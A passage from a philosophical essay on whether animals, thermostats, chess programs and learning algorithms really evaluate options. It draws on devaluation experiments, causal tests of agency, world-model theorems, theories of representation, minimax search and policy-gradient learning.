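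An experimenter can also reverse the causal link, so that the action prevents the reward. Heyes and Dickinson (1995), in *Folk Psychology Won't Go Away*, describe a pigeon that had learned to peck at a visual signal for food. The experimenters then withheld the food whenever the bird pecked. The signal lost its appeal and the bird stopped pecking. Food then followed the signal again, and the bird went back to pecking. It went through this cycle twice in 40 trials, and Heyes and Dickinson say that such cycles can often continue indefinitely.

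Food that arrived without a peck made the bird start pecking again. If the bird had pecked because it believed that pecking produced food, this should have changed its mind. Outside the laboratory, the same behaviour would look sensible, because approaching a signal for food usually does lead to food. Heyes and Dickinson concluded that good adaptation to a natural environment is not evidence that the individual animal reasons, because evolution may have produced the behaviour. We have to test the animal where its actions no longer have their usual results.

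A failed test is weaker evidence than a passed one. When hungry rats become thirsty instead, they change how hard they work for sugar solution only if they have previously drunk it while thirsty. An experimenter who didn't know this could mistake a deliberate action for a habit.

### Changing what an action does

In *Discovering Agents*, Kenton, Kumar and colleagues (2022) extended this approach to systems of any kind. They define an agent, roughly, as a system that would adapt its policy if its actions affected the world differently. A rock that happens to be the right size to block a pipe is not an agent, because it would not change if the pipe were wider.

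Their main example is a mouse in the middle of three squares in a row. It chooses to go left or right, but the floor is icy, so it ends up where it chose with probability 0.75 and slips the other way with probability 0.25. Cheese is in the right square with probability 0.9 and otherwise in the left. The causal diagram is

choice → position → cheese.

If the mouse chooses right, its chance of getting the cheese is 0.75 × 0.9 + 0.25 × 0.1 = 0.70. If it chooses left, the chance is 0.30. The experimenter can now change how either arrow works:

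| Chance of ending up where it chose | Chance that cheese is on the right | Success if it chooses right | Success if it chooses left |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.75 | 0.9 | 0.70 | 0.30 |
| 0.75 | 0.1 | 0.30 | 0.70 |
| 0.25 | 0.9 | 0.30 | 0.70 |

If the mouse learns about the change and switches to left in the second and third rows, its policy depends on where the cheese is and on what the ice does. The experimenter then removes causal links to find out whether the mouse cares about position or cheese for its own sake. If a coin toss decides whether the mouse gets cheese, wherever it stands, it has no reason to respond to changes in the ice, so position was only a means to cheese. If its choice has no effect on its position, it has no reason to respond to changes in the location of the cheese either. The method uses this pattern to identify the choice as a decision and the cheese as its goal.

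The last step also excludes the pebble. A pebble will take a different path if someone digs a trench in the hillside, but it would do so regardless of where the new path led.

On this view, a thermostat is not an agent by itself, but the thermostat together with the process that created it is. If someone rewires a heater so that it cools the room, the existing thermostat will keep switching it on when the room is cold. But if the designers had known about the rewiring, they would have built the thermostat differently. Kenton and colleagues treat most trained AI policies in the same way. The training process would have produced a different policy in a different world, but a policy that no longer learns will not adapt.

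They consider it an insight that simple agents get much of their goal-directedness from whatever created them. This seems right, but then the thermostat's designers weighed the options rather than the thermostat itself, as with the chess program that only follows rules.

Their test is also easier to pass than devaluation in one respect. They suggest repeating the mouse's trials under the new conditions and measuring its policy once learning has settled. A mouse with only cached values would pass, because its value for "right" would fall after enough trips without cheese. Adams's heavily trained rats also changed their behaviour once they could taste the results. The test therefore detects systems that learn from consequences, including those that can't anticipate them.

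The result also depends on which variables the experimenter includes. In one common design for a learning program, a *critic* estimates the reward for each action and an *actor* uses those estimates to choose actions. If the diagram includes both parts, the method finds two agents, because the actor adapts to what the critic rewards it for and the critic adapts to how actions affect the world. With a coarser diagram, the method finds one. Kenton and colleagues accept that what counts as a decision depends on the choice of variables. The finer diagram reveals more about how the program evaluates its actions, but only because someone has looked inside the program and decided to treat the critic's estimates as a variable.

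### Recovering a model by asking questions

In *General agents contain world models*, Richens, Abel and colleagues (2025) tried to prove something about the inside of a system from its competence alone. They asked whether an agent could be good at many tasks without having learned a *world model*, by which they mean a model that gives the probability that a particular action in a particular state leads to each possible next state. *Robust agents learn causal world models* (2024) presents a related result about agents that adapt to many changes in their environment, while in the 2025 paper the environment stays the same and the goals change.

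Richens and colleagues assume an environment with a finite number of states and fixed probabilities, in which the agent can see the current state and can eventually reach any state from any other. The agent receives a goal, which may have several parts to complete in order and may offer alternatives, such as "repair the machine or find an engineer". For every goal with up to n parts, the agent's probability of success must be at least 1 − δ times the highest that any agent could achieve. They make no assumptions about the agent's internal workings or training.

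They proved that the policy of such an agent determines an estimate of every transition probability P, with an error of at most

√(2P(1 − P) / ((n − 1)(1 − δ))).

If P is 0.3 and the agent handles goals with 101 parts as well as possible, the error is at most about 0.065. If the agent does only half as well, the maximum error rises to about 0.092. An agent that performs poorly can therefore still reveal a good deal about its world, provided it can pursue long goals.

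The proof gives the agent a series of either-or goals. Suppose a robot can push a heavy door, and each push opens it with probability 0.3. We tell the robot to push the door ten times and get it to open either at most r times or more than r times. The robot must commit to one of these with its first move, say by pressing a green button for "at most" or a red one for "more than".

When r is 2, the chance of at most two openings in ten pushes is 0.38, so a good robot presses red. When r is 3, the chance of at most three is 0.65, so it presses green. A good robot switches at three only if the door opens with a probability between about 0.26 and 0.35, so we can estimate that probability without touching the door, just by watching which button the robot presses. With 100 pushes, a switch at 30 would narrow the range to between about 0.296 and 0.306.

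Richens and colleagues also tested a simplified version of the procedure on agents in a random environment with 20 states and five actions. All the agents failed completely at some goals, which violates the theorem's assumption, but the procedure still recovered the transition probabilities with a low average error. The error fell as the agents learned to handle longer goals. *General Agents Contain World Models, even under Partial Observability and Stochasticity* (2026) extends the result beyond fully observed environments.

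The theorem does not cover agents whose goals concern only the next state. Richens and colleagues proved that even a perfect agent of this kind need not reveal anything about the transition probabilities. An agent that has to open a door with its next push needs to know only which way of pushing works best, not how often it works.

### Was the model in the agent?

One answer is that the model must have been inside the robot, because it couldn't have come from anywhere else. The questioner uses the same procedure for every agent and knows nothing about the door. If the robot had learned on a door that opened 60% of the time, it would have switched buttons at a higher number, and the questioner would have recovered a higher probability. This differs from Barta's pebble, where the observer supplied the physics. It also differs from Savage's theorem, which, as Richens and colleagues point out,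 might let us assign beliefs to an agent that acts at random and has learned nothing.

The other answer is that the robot has no model, and the questioner built one from facts about what the robot would do. Suppose the robot contains only a list of instructions: press red when r is 0, 1 or 2, and green when r is 3 or more. Nothing in the list stands for the door's probability of opening. The questioner gets that number by asking about every r, finding where the answers change and doing some arithmetic, none of which the robot does.

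Both answers seem right, but to different questions. The information is in the robot, since the questioner could not have recovered it otherwise. This does not show whether the robot has a state that stands for the probability and uses that state when choosing a button. Richens and colleagues state that they prove the policy encodes a model, not that the agent uses one to plan. *An Introduction to World Models for Generalist Agents* (2026) calls the term "world model" ambiguous and notes that one can view even a policy as implicitly containing a model.

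### A machine that looks up every answer

The list of buttons is a small version of a machine that philosophers have used to argue against behavioural tests in general. John McCarthy mentioned the idea in 1956, and Ned Block developed it in 1981. In Block's version, programmers write down every sensible conversation that could take place in an hour. At each turn, the machine finds a stored conversation that begins with everything said so far and prints the next line. It could converse as well as a person just by looking up stored lines.

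Block argues in *Psychologism and Behaviorism* that two systems could behave identically in all actual and possible circumstances and still process information differently. This challenges the view that behaviour under changed conditions is enough. For example, a mechanical rat could have a table that lists the right movement for every possible history. For the history "sugar pellets from the lever, then illness from sugar pellets", the entry would be "groom". This rat would pass the devaluation test and would stop pressing the lever when pressing prevented a reward, but it would contain no score for pressing that anyone could change.

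*Behaviorism and psychologism* argues that Block's machine lacks intelligence because of its linguistic behaviour, not its internal process. Even if this is right about intelligence, it doesn't help much with evaluation, which is by definition a process.

A better reply is that nobody could build the machine. If a person can make any of 1,000 remarks at each of 30 turns, there are 10⁹⁰ possible sequences of remarks, far more than the roughly 10⁸⁰ atoms in the observable universe. Block's argument only requires the machine to be possible in principle, so this doesn't refute it, but it does give us reason to think that the systems we actually meet work some other way.

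The same reasoning works for much simpler tasks. A box might have ten levers, each of which delivers one of ten foods, and illness might make any of the foods unattractive. There are 10¹⁰ ways to connect levers to foods and 2¹⁰ ways to make foods good or bad, which gives about ten trillion cases. A table would need a separate entry for each case, whereas a system that stores what each lever delivers and what each food is worth needs only twenty entries. If a small system gives the right answer in cases that we pick at random after it has finished learning, it is almost certainly combining reusable pieces of knowledge rather than looking up each answer.

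This makes the behavioural evidence much stronger, but it relies on an internal fact about the system, namely how much it can store. It also doesn't show which pieces the system combines.

### A store of expected futures

The *successor representation*, which Peter Dayan introduced in 1993, is compact and can let a system pass a devaluation test without working through the consequences of each action step by step. For each place or action, it stores how often the system can expect to visit each place afterwards, usually giving later visits less weight. To score an action, the system multiplies each expected number of visits by the current reward at that place and adds up the results.

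Suppose a rat can go left into a room that leads to box A, or right into a room that leads to box B. It has stored that going left leads to one expected visit to A, and that going right leads to one expected visit to B. If the food in A is worth 5 and the food in B is worth 3, left scores 5 and right scores 3. The experimenter then takes the rat out of the maze and makes the food in A worthless to it. Left immediately scores 0, and the rat goes right when it returns. The rat passes the test without tracing the route from the left turn through the room to the box.

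A different change reveals the shortcut. Starting again with the original rewards, the experimenter places the rat directly in each room, where it learns that the left room now leads to B and the right room to A. A rat that stores each step separately can combine the steps and go right, towards the better food. A rat with the successor representation still expects to reach A after going left, because it has not made the whole journey since the change, so it goes left and gets the worse food.

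Ida Momennejad and colleagues used this contrast in experiments on people, published in 2017. Participants adjusted somewhat to changed routes, but more readily to changed rewards. This suggests that people use something like the successor representation along with another method that can put separate steps together.

A rat that relied entirely on the successor representation would still score both turns and choose based on those scores. It would therefore be evaluating its options, as evaluation is defined here, even though it would never simulate what would happen if it took them.

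## The view that internal states must stand for options and values

A rat that stores how often it can expect to reach each box and a mechanical rat that looks up each turn in a table might turn the same way in every maze, but only the first scores going left and going right. Anyone who thinks this difference matters has to explain what would make something inside a rat or a machine stand for "going left" or for how good going left would be.

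On this *realist* view, a system weighs its options only if it contains identifiable physical states that carry information about each option, it uses them for that information, and they can be wrong. The commenter conchis wanted states like these, but didn't explain how to recognise one. Philosophers have worked on this problem for representations in general.

### What makes a state a representation?

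Cognitive scientists often explain how a person or machine performs a task by proposing that things inside it stand for other things (Martínez, *Mental Representation*, 2025). In *Representation in Cognitive Science*, Shea (2018) gives the example of Charles Babbage's difference engine, a mechanical calculator whose cogs stand for numbers. It can multiply because it turns the cogs in ways that correspond to operations on numbers. But people decided what the cogs stand for, and nobody decided what the neurons in a brain stand for.

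The philosopher William Ramsey argued in *Representation Reconsidered* (2007) that scientists use the word "representation" too freely. Ward (2026), in *Directive representation and the Job Description Challenge*, explains that Ramsey distinguished what a representation is about from what makes something work as a representation at all. Ramsey called explaining the second the "job description challenge". Meeting it requires explaining, in causal or computational terms, how a system uses an internal state and why what the state is about matters to that use.

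Ramsey thought that many supposed representations aren't representations. The immune system reacts reliably to infections, but we wouldn't say that its job is to represent them. A state that reliably responds to one thing and then triggers another is only a relay switch. If we count every relay switch as a representation, the claim that brains use representations becomes almost empty. Some philosophers think this is too strict for detectors that belong to a larger cognitive system. Ramsey did accept that many conventional computer models use representations, because they solve a problem by simulating it, and we can explain their success by treating parts of the simulation as standing for parts of the problem.

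Shea's account starts from something a system does reliably in varied circumstances because evolution or learning has favoured it. A squirrel reaching a bird feeder is one example. If a state inside the squirrel correlates with the feeder's location, and this correlation helps explain how the squirrel keeps getting there, the state represents the location. A state can also represent something by sharing its structure, as a map does. Yetman (2025), in *Representation in large language models*, defends such explanations because a single one that mentions the squirrel's goal and its knowledge of the surroundings covers many physically different ways of reaching the feeder. This argument is close to Dennett's point about the stockbroker.

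Harding, in *Operationalising Representation in Natural Language Processing* (2023), turned ideas like these into tests for neural networks that process language. Harding proposed three criteria for saying that a network's activity represents some property of its input:

- **Information:** the activity carries information about the property.
- **Use:** the network uses that information to perform its task.
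- **Misrepresentation:** the activity could, at least in principle, get the property wrong.

Harding tests for information with a probe. The quantity of interest is the *mutual information* between the property Z and the activity h,

I(Z; h) = H(Z) − H(Z | h),

where H(Z) is our uncertainty about Z before we see the activity and H(Z | h) is the uncertainty that remains afterwards. For example, if the right arm of a maze is equally likely to hold one pellet or two, the initial uncertainty is 1 bit. If a rat's neurons let us guess the amount correctly 90% of the time, whichever it is, about 0.47 bits of uncertainty remain, so the neurons carry about 0.53 bits.

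A probe can succeed by picking up something that merely tends to accompany the property it is meant to detect. Herrmann and Levinstein (2024) describe probes in *Standards for Belief Representations in LLMs* that seemed to detect whether a language model took a sentence to be true. Their accuracy on common facts fell from over 80% to between 40% and 60% once the test included negated sentences, such as "Paris is not the capital of France".

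To test whether a network uses information about a property, we remove that information, leave everything else alone and check whether the network gets worse at its task. This is difficult because the same activity carries information about many things. To complete "The man with the children … at us" with "waves" and not "wave", a network has to keep track of "man" being singular. Erasing this information might also erase the information that "children" is plural. We also don't know how the rest of the network uses the activity, so Harding requires an intervention that makes the output of every plausible probe less certain about the property.

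Misrepresentation is on the list because we also want to explain failures. Suppose a network classifies "John danced waltzes across the room" as ungrammatical, and a researcher suspects that it represented "waltzes" as a verb. This explanation makes sense only if the activity that normally stands for verbs can also occur for a noun.

### Information that the system could use, and information that it does use

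Baker, Lange and colleagues (2026), in *Use and usability*, found that researchers in different fields differ in how much they require of a representation, and sorted their concepts of representation into three levels. At the least demanding level, a state represents anything it carries information about, so your heart rate represents how excited you are. At the next level, the information also has to be relevant to the system's goals or be in a format the system could use. Researchers often test the format by checking whether a simple decoder can read it. At the most demanding level, the state has to affect what the system does.

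They illustrate the last step with monkeys that watch a field of moving dots and judge its overall direction. Several parts of the nervous system may carry information about the dots, but experimenters can change the monkey's judgement by intervening in one area, called MT. This is important evidence that the monkey uses the information there.

Baker and colleagues don't think the more demanding levels are more correct, since different levels suit different research projects. But we need the most demanding level for choice, because a choice depends on the process of evaluation. Information alone isn't enough, since even the pieces on a chessboard carry enough information for a decoder to work out the best move. A chess program's calculation puts that information into a form the program can use to compare moves.

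### Does a representation have to be able to be wrong?

Information alone can't account for error. *Does ChatGPT Have a Mind?* (2024) notes that, in the philosopher Fred Dretske's sense, a state can carry the information that something is so only if it is so. Weaker notions, such as mutual information, don't identify errors either. Baker and colleagues give the example of someone wearing prism glasses that flip the image entering their eyes, who reaches to the left for an object on the right. Flipping the image loses no information, so this person's visual system carries as much information about the object as anyone else's. We can identify the error only by considering how the brain uses that information.

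Parra-Barrero and Sandamirskaya (2022), in *What does it mean to represent?*, go further and require that the system itself be able to discover its own errors. If you mistake a rope for a snake, you expect it to move and bite, and you can find out later that it can't. They contrast this with a simple network that estimates age from photographs by detecting wrinkles. If it classifies a young face with painted wrinkles as old, it hasn't made a mistake from its own point of view, because the wrinkles are there.

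Yetman does not include misrepresentation in the list of conditions. The accuracy of a representation doesn't determine whether using it will succeed. A driver who always holds an accurate map of Toronto the wrong way round will consistently get lost, while a map that is wrong about everything except the highways will still serve a driver who uses only highways. Yetman adds that knowledge is a kind of representation, although nobody can know something false.

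These examples don't seem to count against Harding's criterion, which requires only that error be possible. The map with the wrong side streets misrepresents Toronto, and Harding accepts that misrepresentation doesn't always harm performance. The brain state that now amounts to knowing that it is raining could have occurred on a dry day, when it would have been a false belief.

Herrmann and Levinstein have a better reason for leaving the criterion out, at least for representations of truth. Experimenters test whether a model uses such a representation by switching it from "true" to "false" and checking whether the model's answers get worse. A state that passes this test can be wrong, so a separate criterion requiring this is redundant. The same should apply to scores. If an experimenter can give a bad option a high score and the system then chooses that option, the score can be wrong.

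A stricter requirement, that the system can detect its own errors, would exclude too many systems. Some chess programs take extra time when a deeper search lowers the score of their top-ranked move, which is a little like noticing a mistake, but a program without this feature can still compare its moves.

### Four requirements for options and values

For a choice, the general criteria lead to four more specific requirements:

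1. The system has a different state for each option it considers, including those it does not take.
2. These states are present before the choice is fixed.
3. A further state scores or ranks the options.
4. If someone changes the score of one option and leaves everything else alone, the choice changes when, and only when, the new scores predict that it should.

The states for different options can be in the same place, since a program can use the same memory cell for one move after another. The timing of these states matters because a system might work out what it missed only after acting, as people do when they regret something. In a deterministic system, a choice is "fixed" once no further change to the scores could alter it.

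The scores also have to be comparable. A system can't directly compare a 7 for the left arm with a 12 for the right if the two numbers are on different scales. This requirement is similar to what Herrmann and Levinstein call *uniformity*, which is that a model should represent truth in the same way whether a sentence is about cities or numbers.

A system that meets only the first three requirements might score all its options and then follow a habit.

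### Options and forecasts

A system might also predict its own behaviour, and a state that stands for "I will probably go left" could look much like one that stands for the option of going left. In *Objects of Choice*, Schwarz (2020) asks how an agent must represent its options, which helps to distinguish the two states.

Suppose you find a blueberry, but for all you know it might be a poisonous tutsan berry. "Eat a blueberry" correctly describes something you can do, but if you evaluated the act under that description, you would ignore the risk of poisoning. Schwarz concludes that an option should include only what the agent can settle just by making a decision.

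Even "move left" includes too much for a robot on a floor that may be slippery. Schwarz suggests giving the robot an internal tag for each command it can send to its motors. The tag L\* stands for the command L, in the sense that choosing L\* reliably causes the robot to send L. The tag doesn't have to describe the movement. The robot can learn from experience how likely it is to move left if it chooses L\*.

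We can add payoffs to Schwarz's example. Suppose the robot would gain 10 by reaching a charger on the left, and expects to get there with probability 0.8 if it chooses L\*. If it fails, it stays where it is and gains nothing. If it chooses R\*, it is sure to reach a smaller charger worth 6. The score for L\* is 0.8 × 10 = 8, so the robot goes left. If it learns that the floor is slippery and the probability falls to 0.5, the score for L\* drops to 5 and it goes right.

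Now suppose that another part of the robot uses a forecast of 0.9 for left and 0.1 for right to point the camera in the direction the robot is likely to go. An experimenter who recorded these two numbers could easily mistake them for scores, because there is a separate state for each direction, both states are present before the robot moves, and the number is higher for the direction it then takes.

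If the experimenter raises the payoff on the right from 6 to 12, the forecast for left should fall almost to 0, but the score for L\* stays at 8 because it depends only on what would happen if the robot chose L\*. This comparison could mislead us if a system scores each option relative to the others, so changing the forecast and the score directly is a better test. Raising the forecast for right makes the camera swing to the right, but the robot still goes left. The robot goes right if the experimenter raises the score for R\* above 8.

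L\* is more than a relay switch for the motors, because the robot can also use it to work out what would follow from going left without going left. No relay switch does this, and it seems to be what Ramsey was asking for. If L\* only directed the motors, it might not count as a representation. Ward argues that a state that directs behaviour is a representation only if it can bring about an outcome in different ways. A state in the premotor cortex that makes a monkey grasp an object may qualify, because the movements that follow depend on the object's shape and the position of the hand. A spinal neuron that simply makes a muscle contract doesn't qualify. L\* always produces the same command, so as a directive it looks more like the spinal neuron.

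### A chess program that looks two moves ahead

A conventional chess program does the same job with its list of moves. Suppose it is playing White and choosing between castling, taking a pawn and advancing a knight, and Black has three possible replies to each. The program scores the position after each reply, using pawns as the unit, so +2 means White is about two pawns ahead. It assumes Black will choose the reply that is worst for White, so each move's score is the lowest of its three numbers. This procedure is called *minimax*, and here it searches two *plies*, one move by each player.

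| White's move | Scores after Black's three replies | Score with full search | Score with pruning (explained below) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Castle | 1, 3, 2 | 1 | 1 |
| Take the pawn | 0, −5, 2 | −5 | at most 0 |
| Advance the knight | 4, 2, 6 | 2 | 2 |

The program begins by writing the three moves in a list. It also has a *best-so-far* variable, which holds a move and its score. This variable starts with no move and a score of minus infinity.

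The program castles on an internal copy of the board, tries Black's replies and gets a score of 1. This beats minus infinity, so best-so-far becomes "castle, 1". Taking the pawn scores −5, which doesn't beat 1, so best-so-far stays the same. Advancing the knight scores 2, so best-so-far becomes "advance the knight, 2". The list is now finished, and the program advances the knight.

The program has a separate entry for each move, including the two it rejects, and these entries are present before the choice is fixed. If a programmer stops the program after it has scored taking the pawn, best-so-far still contains castling, and the final choice depends on a score that the program hasn't calculated yet.

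The programmer can then test the scores by replacing the −5 with 3 just before the program compares it with best-so-far. Taking the pawn becomes the best move so far, and the program plays it because the knight's 2 doesn't beat 3. If the programmer writes 1.5 instead, taking the pawn replaces castling as the best move so far, but the knight's move then replaces it, and the program plays the same move as before. The choice changes only if the new score is at least 2, the knight's score. The effect of a simple command to take the pawn wouldn't depend on the knight's score.

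The timing of the intervention matters too. If the programmer changes the −5 after the comparison, nothing happens, because the program never reads that number again. An experimenter who intervened too late could wrongly conclude that the program doesn't use the score.

When the programmer writes 3, the program also makes a serious mistake. It takes the pawn, and Black can then put White five pawns behind. The obvious explanation is that the score for taking the pawn was wrong.

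The program also has entries and scores for Black's nine replies, but these are not its options, because choosing one of them would not make the program play it. In a search like this, a program couldn't make most of the moves it represents and scores now. A decoder that finds a move and a score inside a system therefore hasn't necessarily found an option. We can check this program by reading its code, but we can't check a trained chess network that way, because nobody has labelled its variables.

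### Rejecting a move without knowing its value

Most conventional chess programs avoid some of this work by using *alpha-beta pruning*. When the program examines taking the pawn, it has already given castling a score of 1. Black's first reply to taking the pawn leads to a score of 0. Black can therefore hold White to 0 or less, which is worse than castling, so the program drops the move without scoring the other two replies. It still advances the knight, after scoring seven positions instead of nine.

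The program never calculates that taking the pawn would score −5, only that the score is at most 0. Some versions don't keep the 0 and record only that the move can't beat castling's score of 1.

The order of the list also affects what information the program computes about each move. If it examines the knight move first, it gets an exact score of 2. It can then drop both castling and taking the pawn after one reply each, with bounds of "at most 1" and "at most 0". Castling is six pawns better than taking the pawn, but the bounds don't show which is better, since a move worth at most 1 could be worth −10.

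I think this program still meets the requirement that a further state scores or ranks the options, unless the requirement demands an exact value for every option or a complete ranking. It is enough that the system has a state for each option, such as "at most 0", that settles whether the option can beat the best one found so far. A stricter requirement would imply that the program stopped weighing its options when a programmer gave it a quicker way to reject bad ones, which would be a strange thing to say.

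A decoder trained to predict the true values of rejected moves would do badly on this program, because the program doesn't contain those values. A researcher might wrongly conclude that the program doesn't evaluate the moves it rejects. A better decoder would predict whether each move is worse than the best one found so far.

With pruning, changing one move's score can also change another's. If a programmer raises castling's score from 1 to 8, the program castles, as expected. But it now stops examining the knight move after considering Black's first reply, so the knight's score changes from exactly 2 to "at most 4". With full search, it would have stayed at 2. An experimenter can change only castling's score at first, but can't stop the new score from affecting later calculations.

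### The thermostat and the pebble

An old-fashioned thermostat contains a metal strip that bends as the room cools and switches on the heating. The strip carries information about the temperature, and the thermostat depends on it. The strip can also be wrong, since a candle under it will keep the heating off in a cold room. The strip therefore arguably meets Harding's three criteria for representing temperature, although Ramsey would probably call it a relay switch.

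The thermostat doesn't meet the requirements for options and values. Its strip can't be bent and straight at once, so even if we say that the bent strip stands for "heating on" and the straight strip for "heating off", the thermostat never has a state for the option it isn't taking. It also has no scores for the options, so if someone bends the strip by hand, the heating comes on however bad that would be.

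Unlike a metal strip, a digital thermostat could store a value for each option and compare them. Suppose the target is 20°C, and the thermostat predicts that the room will reach 21°C with the heating on and 17°C with it off. It stores the errors, 1 and 3, and picks the option with the smaller one. If someone changes the stored 1 to a 4, the heating stays off. This thermostat meets all four requirements, even if it keeps the room at much the same temperature as the metal strip would.

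The pebble alone seems easy to exclude because nothing in it corresponds to a path it doesn't take, provided observers can't interpret its molecules however they like. But the pebble and hillside together seem to meet all four requirements. Suppose the pebble rolls towards a fork between two gullies and goes down the left one, which is steeper. The gullies are separate, both are there before the pebble arrives, and their steepness ranks them. If someone digs out the right gully until it is steeper, the pebble goes right.

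The steepness of a gully, however, doesn't stand for anything about the path, because it is part of the path. Digging changes the "score" only by changing the option itself, so the score can't be wrong. The programmer, by contrast, could raise the score for taking the pawn without moving a piece, and the program then made a bad move. The possibility of error therefore matters, and the intervention test covers it only if the experimenter changes the score without changing the option's real consequences.

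## The view that good choices need neither options nor values inside

A system can choose well without anything like the chess program's list of moves and scores. For example, a lane-keeping program might turn the steering wheel one degree left for every ten centimetres the car has drifted right, and do the reverse when the car drifts left. It may steer very well with only a policy that maps the car's position to the wheel's position. It has no entries for the angles it doesn't choose, and no number for how good any angle would be.

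Barta's chess program, with its rules compressed from earlier exploration of the game, would be a more impressive machine of the same kind.

### Evaluation that happened earlier

Whoever wrote the steering formula may have tried hundreds of others and kept the best. Should we count that as evaluation by the program?

Suppose a friend compares six routes to the airport and writes down the turns for the fastest one. A driver who follows the list takes the fastest route without comparing it with any other. If a bridge on that route closes, the friend can suggest the second-fastest route and say how much longer it will take, but the driver can't get either piece of information from the list.

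The program's history also can't change what it is doing now. If a programmer had found the same steering formula by luck, the resulting program would be physically identical, so either both programs evaluate angles while they steer or neither does. The one with the formula found by luck plainly doesn't.

A policy that doesn't score its options can do better than one that compares their scores. *Policy Gradient Methods*, a chapter of Richard Sutton and Andrew Barto's textbook on learning from rewards, describes a corridor of three squares with the exit at the right-hand end. In the middle square the controls work backwards, and the program can't tell the squares apart. A program that scores "left" and "right", takes the one with the higher score and moves at random one time in ten needs more than 44 steps on average to get out if it favours right, and more than 82 if it favours left. A program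 that simply goes right with probability 0.59 needs fewer than 12 on average.

### Action values and action preferences

*Reinforcement learning*, the study of how a system can learn from rewards, has precise terms for the difference between scoring actions and merely favouring them. An *action value* is the reward a system can expect from an action. An *action preference* is a number that makes an action more or less likely, without estimating its reward.

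Suppose action A always pays 1.0 and action B always pays 0.8. A value learner keeps a cached estimate of each action's value, like the rat that presses out of habit. If the estimates start at 0 and move a tenth of the way towards the reward after each try, the estimate for A rises to 0.1, 0.19, 0.271, and eventually settles at 1.0. The estimate for B settles at 0.8. The learner chooses A because A's estimate is higher.

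A *policy-gradient* learner keeps a preference for each action, H_A and H_B, and chooses A with probability

P(A) = e^(H_A) / (e^(H_A) + e^(H_B)).

The learner then changes its preferences to raise its average reward, which is 1.0 × P(A) + 0.8 × (1 − P(A)), or 0.8 + 0.2 × P(A). A small increase in H_A raises this average by 0.2 × P(A) × (1 − P(A)) times the size of the increase, and a small increase in H_B lowers it by the same amount. So we can let the learner add 0.2 × P(A) × (1 − P(A)) to H_A and subtract it from H_B at each step. (A real learner has to estimate this quantity from the rewards it receives, so its path is more erratic.) Both preferences start at 0, which makes P(A) 0.5, and the first step changes H_A to 0.05 and H_B to −0.05.

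| Steps | Value estimates for A and B | Preferences for A and B | Chance that the policy-gradient learner chooses A |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0 and 0 | 0 and 0 | 50% |
| 100 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 1.8 and −1.8 | 97% |
| 1,000 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 3.0 and −3.0 | 99.7% |
| 10,000 | 1.0 and 0.8 | 4.1 and −4.1 | 99.97% |

Both learners come to choose A, but only the value learner's numbers settle. The other learner's preferences keep changing, though more and more slowly, and the gap between them grows without limit. If the value learner put its estimates into the same formula, it would choose A only about 55% of the time, however long it trained, because the gap between its estimates stays at 0.2.

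Adding 1,000 to both preferences does not change the policy, because it multiplies the top and bottom of the formula by e^1000, which cancels out. Learning also continues as before. Adding 1,000 to both value estimates would still leave A ahead, but the estimates would be wrong. They would predict rewards of 1,001.0 and 1,000.8, and learning from the next reward would start to lower them. Preferences of 1,003 and 997 are no more wrong than 3 and −3, because preferences don't estimate reward.

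### Hayden and Niv's case against values in the brain

Many neuroscientists who study choice assume that the brain gives each option a value and then compares the values. Hayden and Niv (2021), in *The case against economic values in the orbitofrontal cortex*, argue that the brain may often not do this. By "value" they mean a number that measures a single item's worth on one scale for every kind of good, regardless of what else is on offer.

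They argue first that we rarely need such numbers. Someone choosing between an orange and a car will take the orange if they are extremely thirsty and the car if they have to get somewhere, without working out what either is worth. Values would be most useful when two options are nearly equal, but then a person could choose at random or repeat an earlier choice. People also seem bad at using a common scale when it would help. For example, they may spend more time choosing between brands of tuna than the savings are worth.

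The next problem is how to identify a value in the brain. Suppose a neuron fires faster for whatever a monkey tends to choose. To show that it represents value and not just preference, we would need a case in which the two differ. But experimenters infer an item's value from the monkey's preferences, so they have no independent measure of value to compare with the neuron's firing. Hayden and Niv call this the "neuroeconomic relativity problem" and consider it insurmountable.

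I think this is too strong, though it is a serious problem for anyone who has only a record of choices and some neurons that correlate with them. We can tell the value learner from the policy-gradient learner by how rewards change their numbers, even though both make the same choices in the long run. If the reward for both actions rises by 10, the value estimates rise by 10, while the gap between the preferences keeps growing as before.

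As an alternative, Hayden and Niv suggest that the brain may learn policies directly. In the actor-critic design they describe, the critic estimates only how much reward to expect from a situation as a whole. If an action yields more reward than this estimate, the actor becomes more likely to repeat it. If four actions yield 1, 2, 3 and 3 drops of juice, the actor may end up with weights of 0, 0, 1 and 0, so that it always takes the third action. These weights don't show that the fourth action is just as good as the third, or that the second is better than the first.

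Bennett, Niv and Langdon (2021), in *Value-free reinforcement learning*, propose policy learning as a minimal model of operant behaviour (behaviour that an animal learns from its consequences). Such models could explain, with fewer assumptions, most of the findings that researchers usually attribute to value learning. Learning which action is better is also often much easier than learning how much better it is.

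### Comparing one attribute at a time

People could also choose without a common scale by following simple rules, or *heuristics*. Suppose someone choosing between two flats takes the cheaper one if the monthly rents differ by more than £200, and otherwise takes the larger one. Flat A costs £900 and has 30 square metres, B costs £1,050 and has 45, and C costs £1,200 and has 60. This person will take B over A and C over B, because the rents differ by only £150 in each case and the flat they take is larger. But they will take A over C, because A is £300 cheaper.

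These choices are circular, so no set of values could produce them. The rule is a version of the *priority heuristic*, which compares options on the most important attribute and moves to the next only if the difference is too small. Hayden and Niv point out that this heuristic explains several well-known oddities in how people choose between gambles. In laboratory studies, people also tend to look up one attribute for all the options before moving on to the next, which we would not expect if they were adding up the value of each option in turn.

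Walasek and Brown (2023), in *Incomparability and Incommensurability in Choice*, go further and argue that there may be no universal scale for the brain to use. They imagine a university choosing between two job candidates. One has an h-index (a measure of how often other researchers cite someone's work) of 62 and a teaching rating of 4 out of 10, and the other has an h-index of 40 and a rating of 7. We can compare the candidates as researchers or as teachers, but Walasek and Brown deny that there is any further quantity, such as "academic quality", by which we could judge whether 22 points of h-index outweigh 3 points of teaching.

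A swarm of bees may also choose a new home without fully evaluating the possible sites. About 20 features of a site matter, but each scout typically checks only three or four, and checks them badly. The scouts return to advertise the sites they liked and compete for supporters until one site wins. The strength of a scout's signal correlates weakly with how good the site is, so an observer could easily mistake it for a measure of the site's overall value.

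These examples are evidence against a common currency, but not against weighing options. The person looking for a flat has both flats in mind and ranks them by rent or size, and the swarm has supporters for several sites at once. The steering program is a much better example of a system that chooses without representing options.

### Do we need a common scale anyway?

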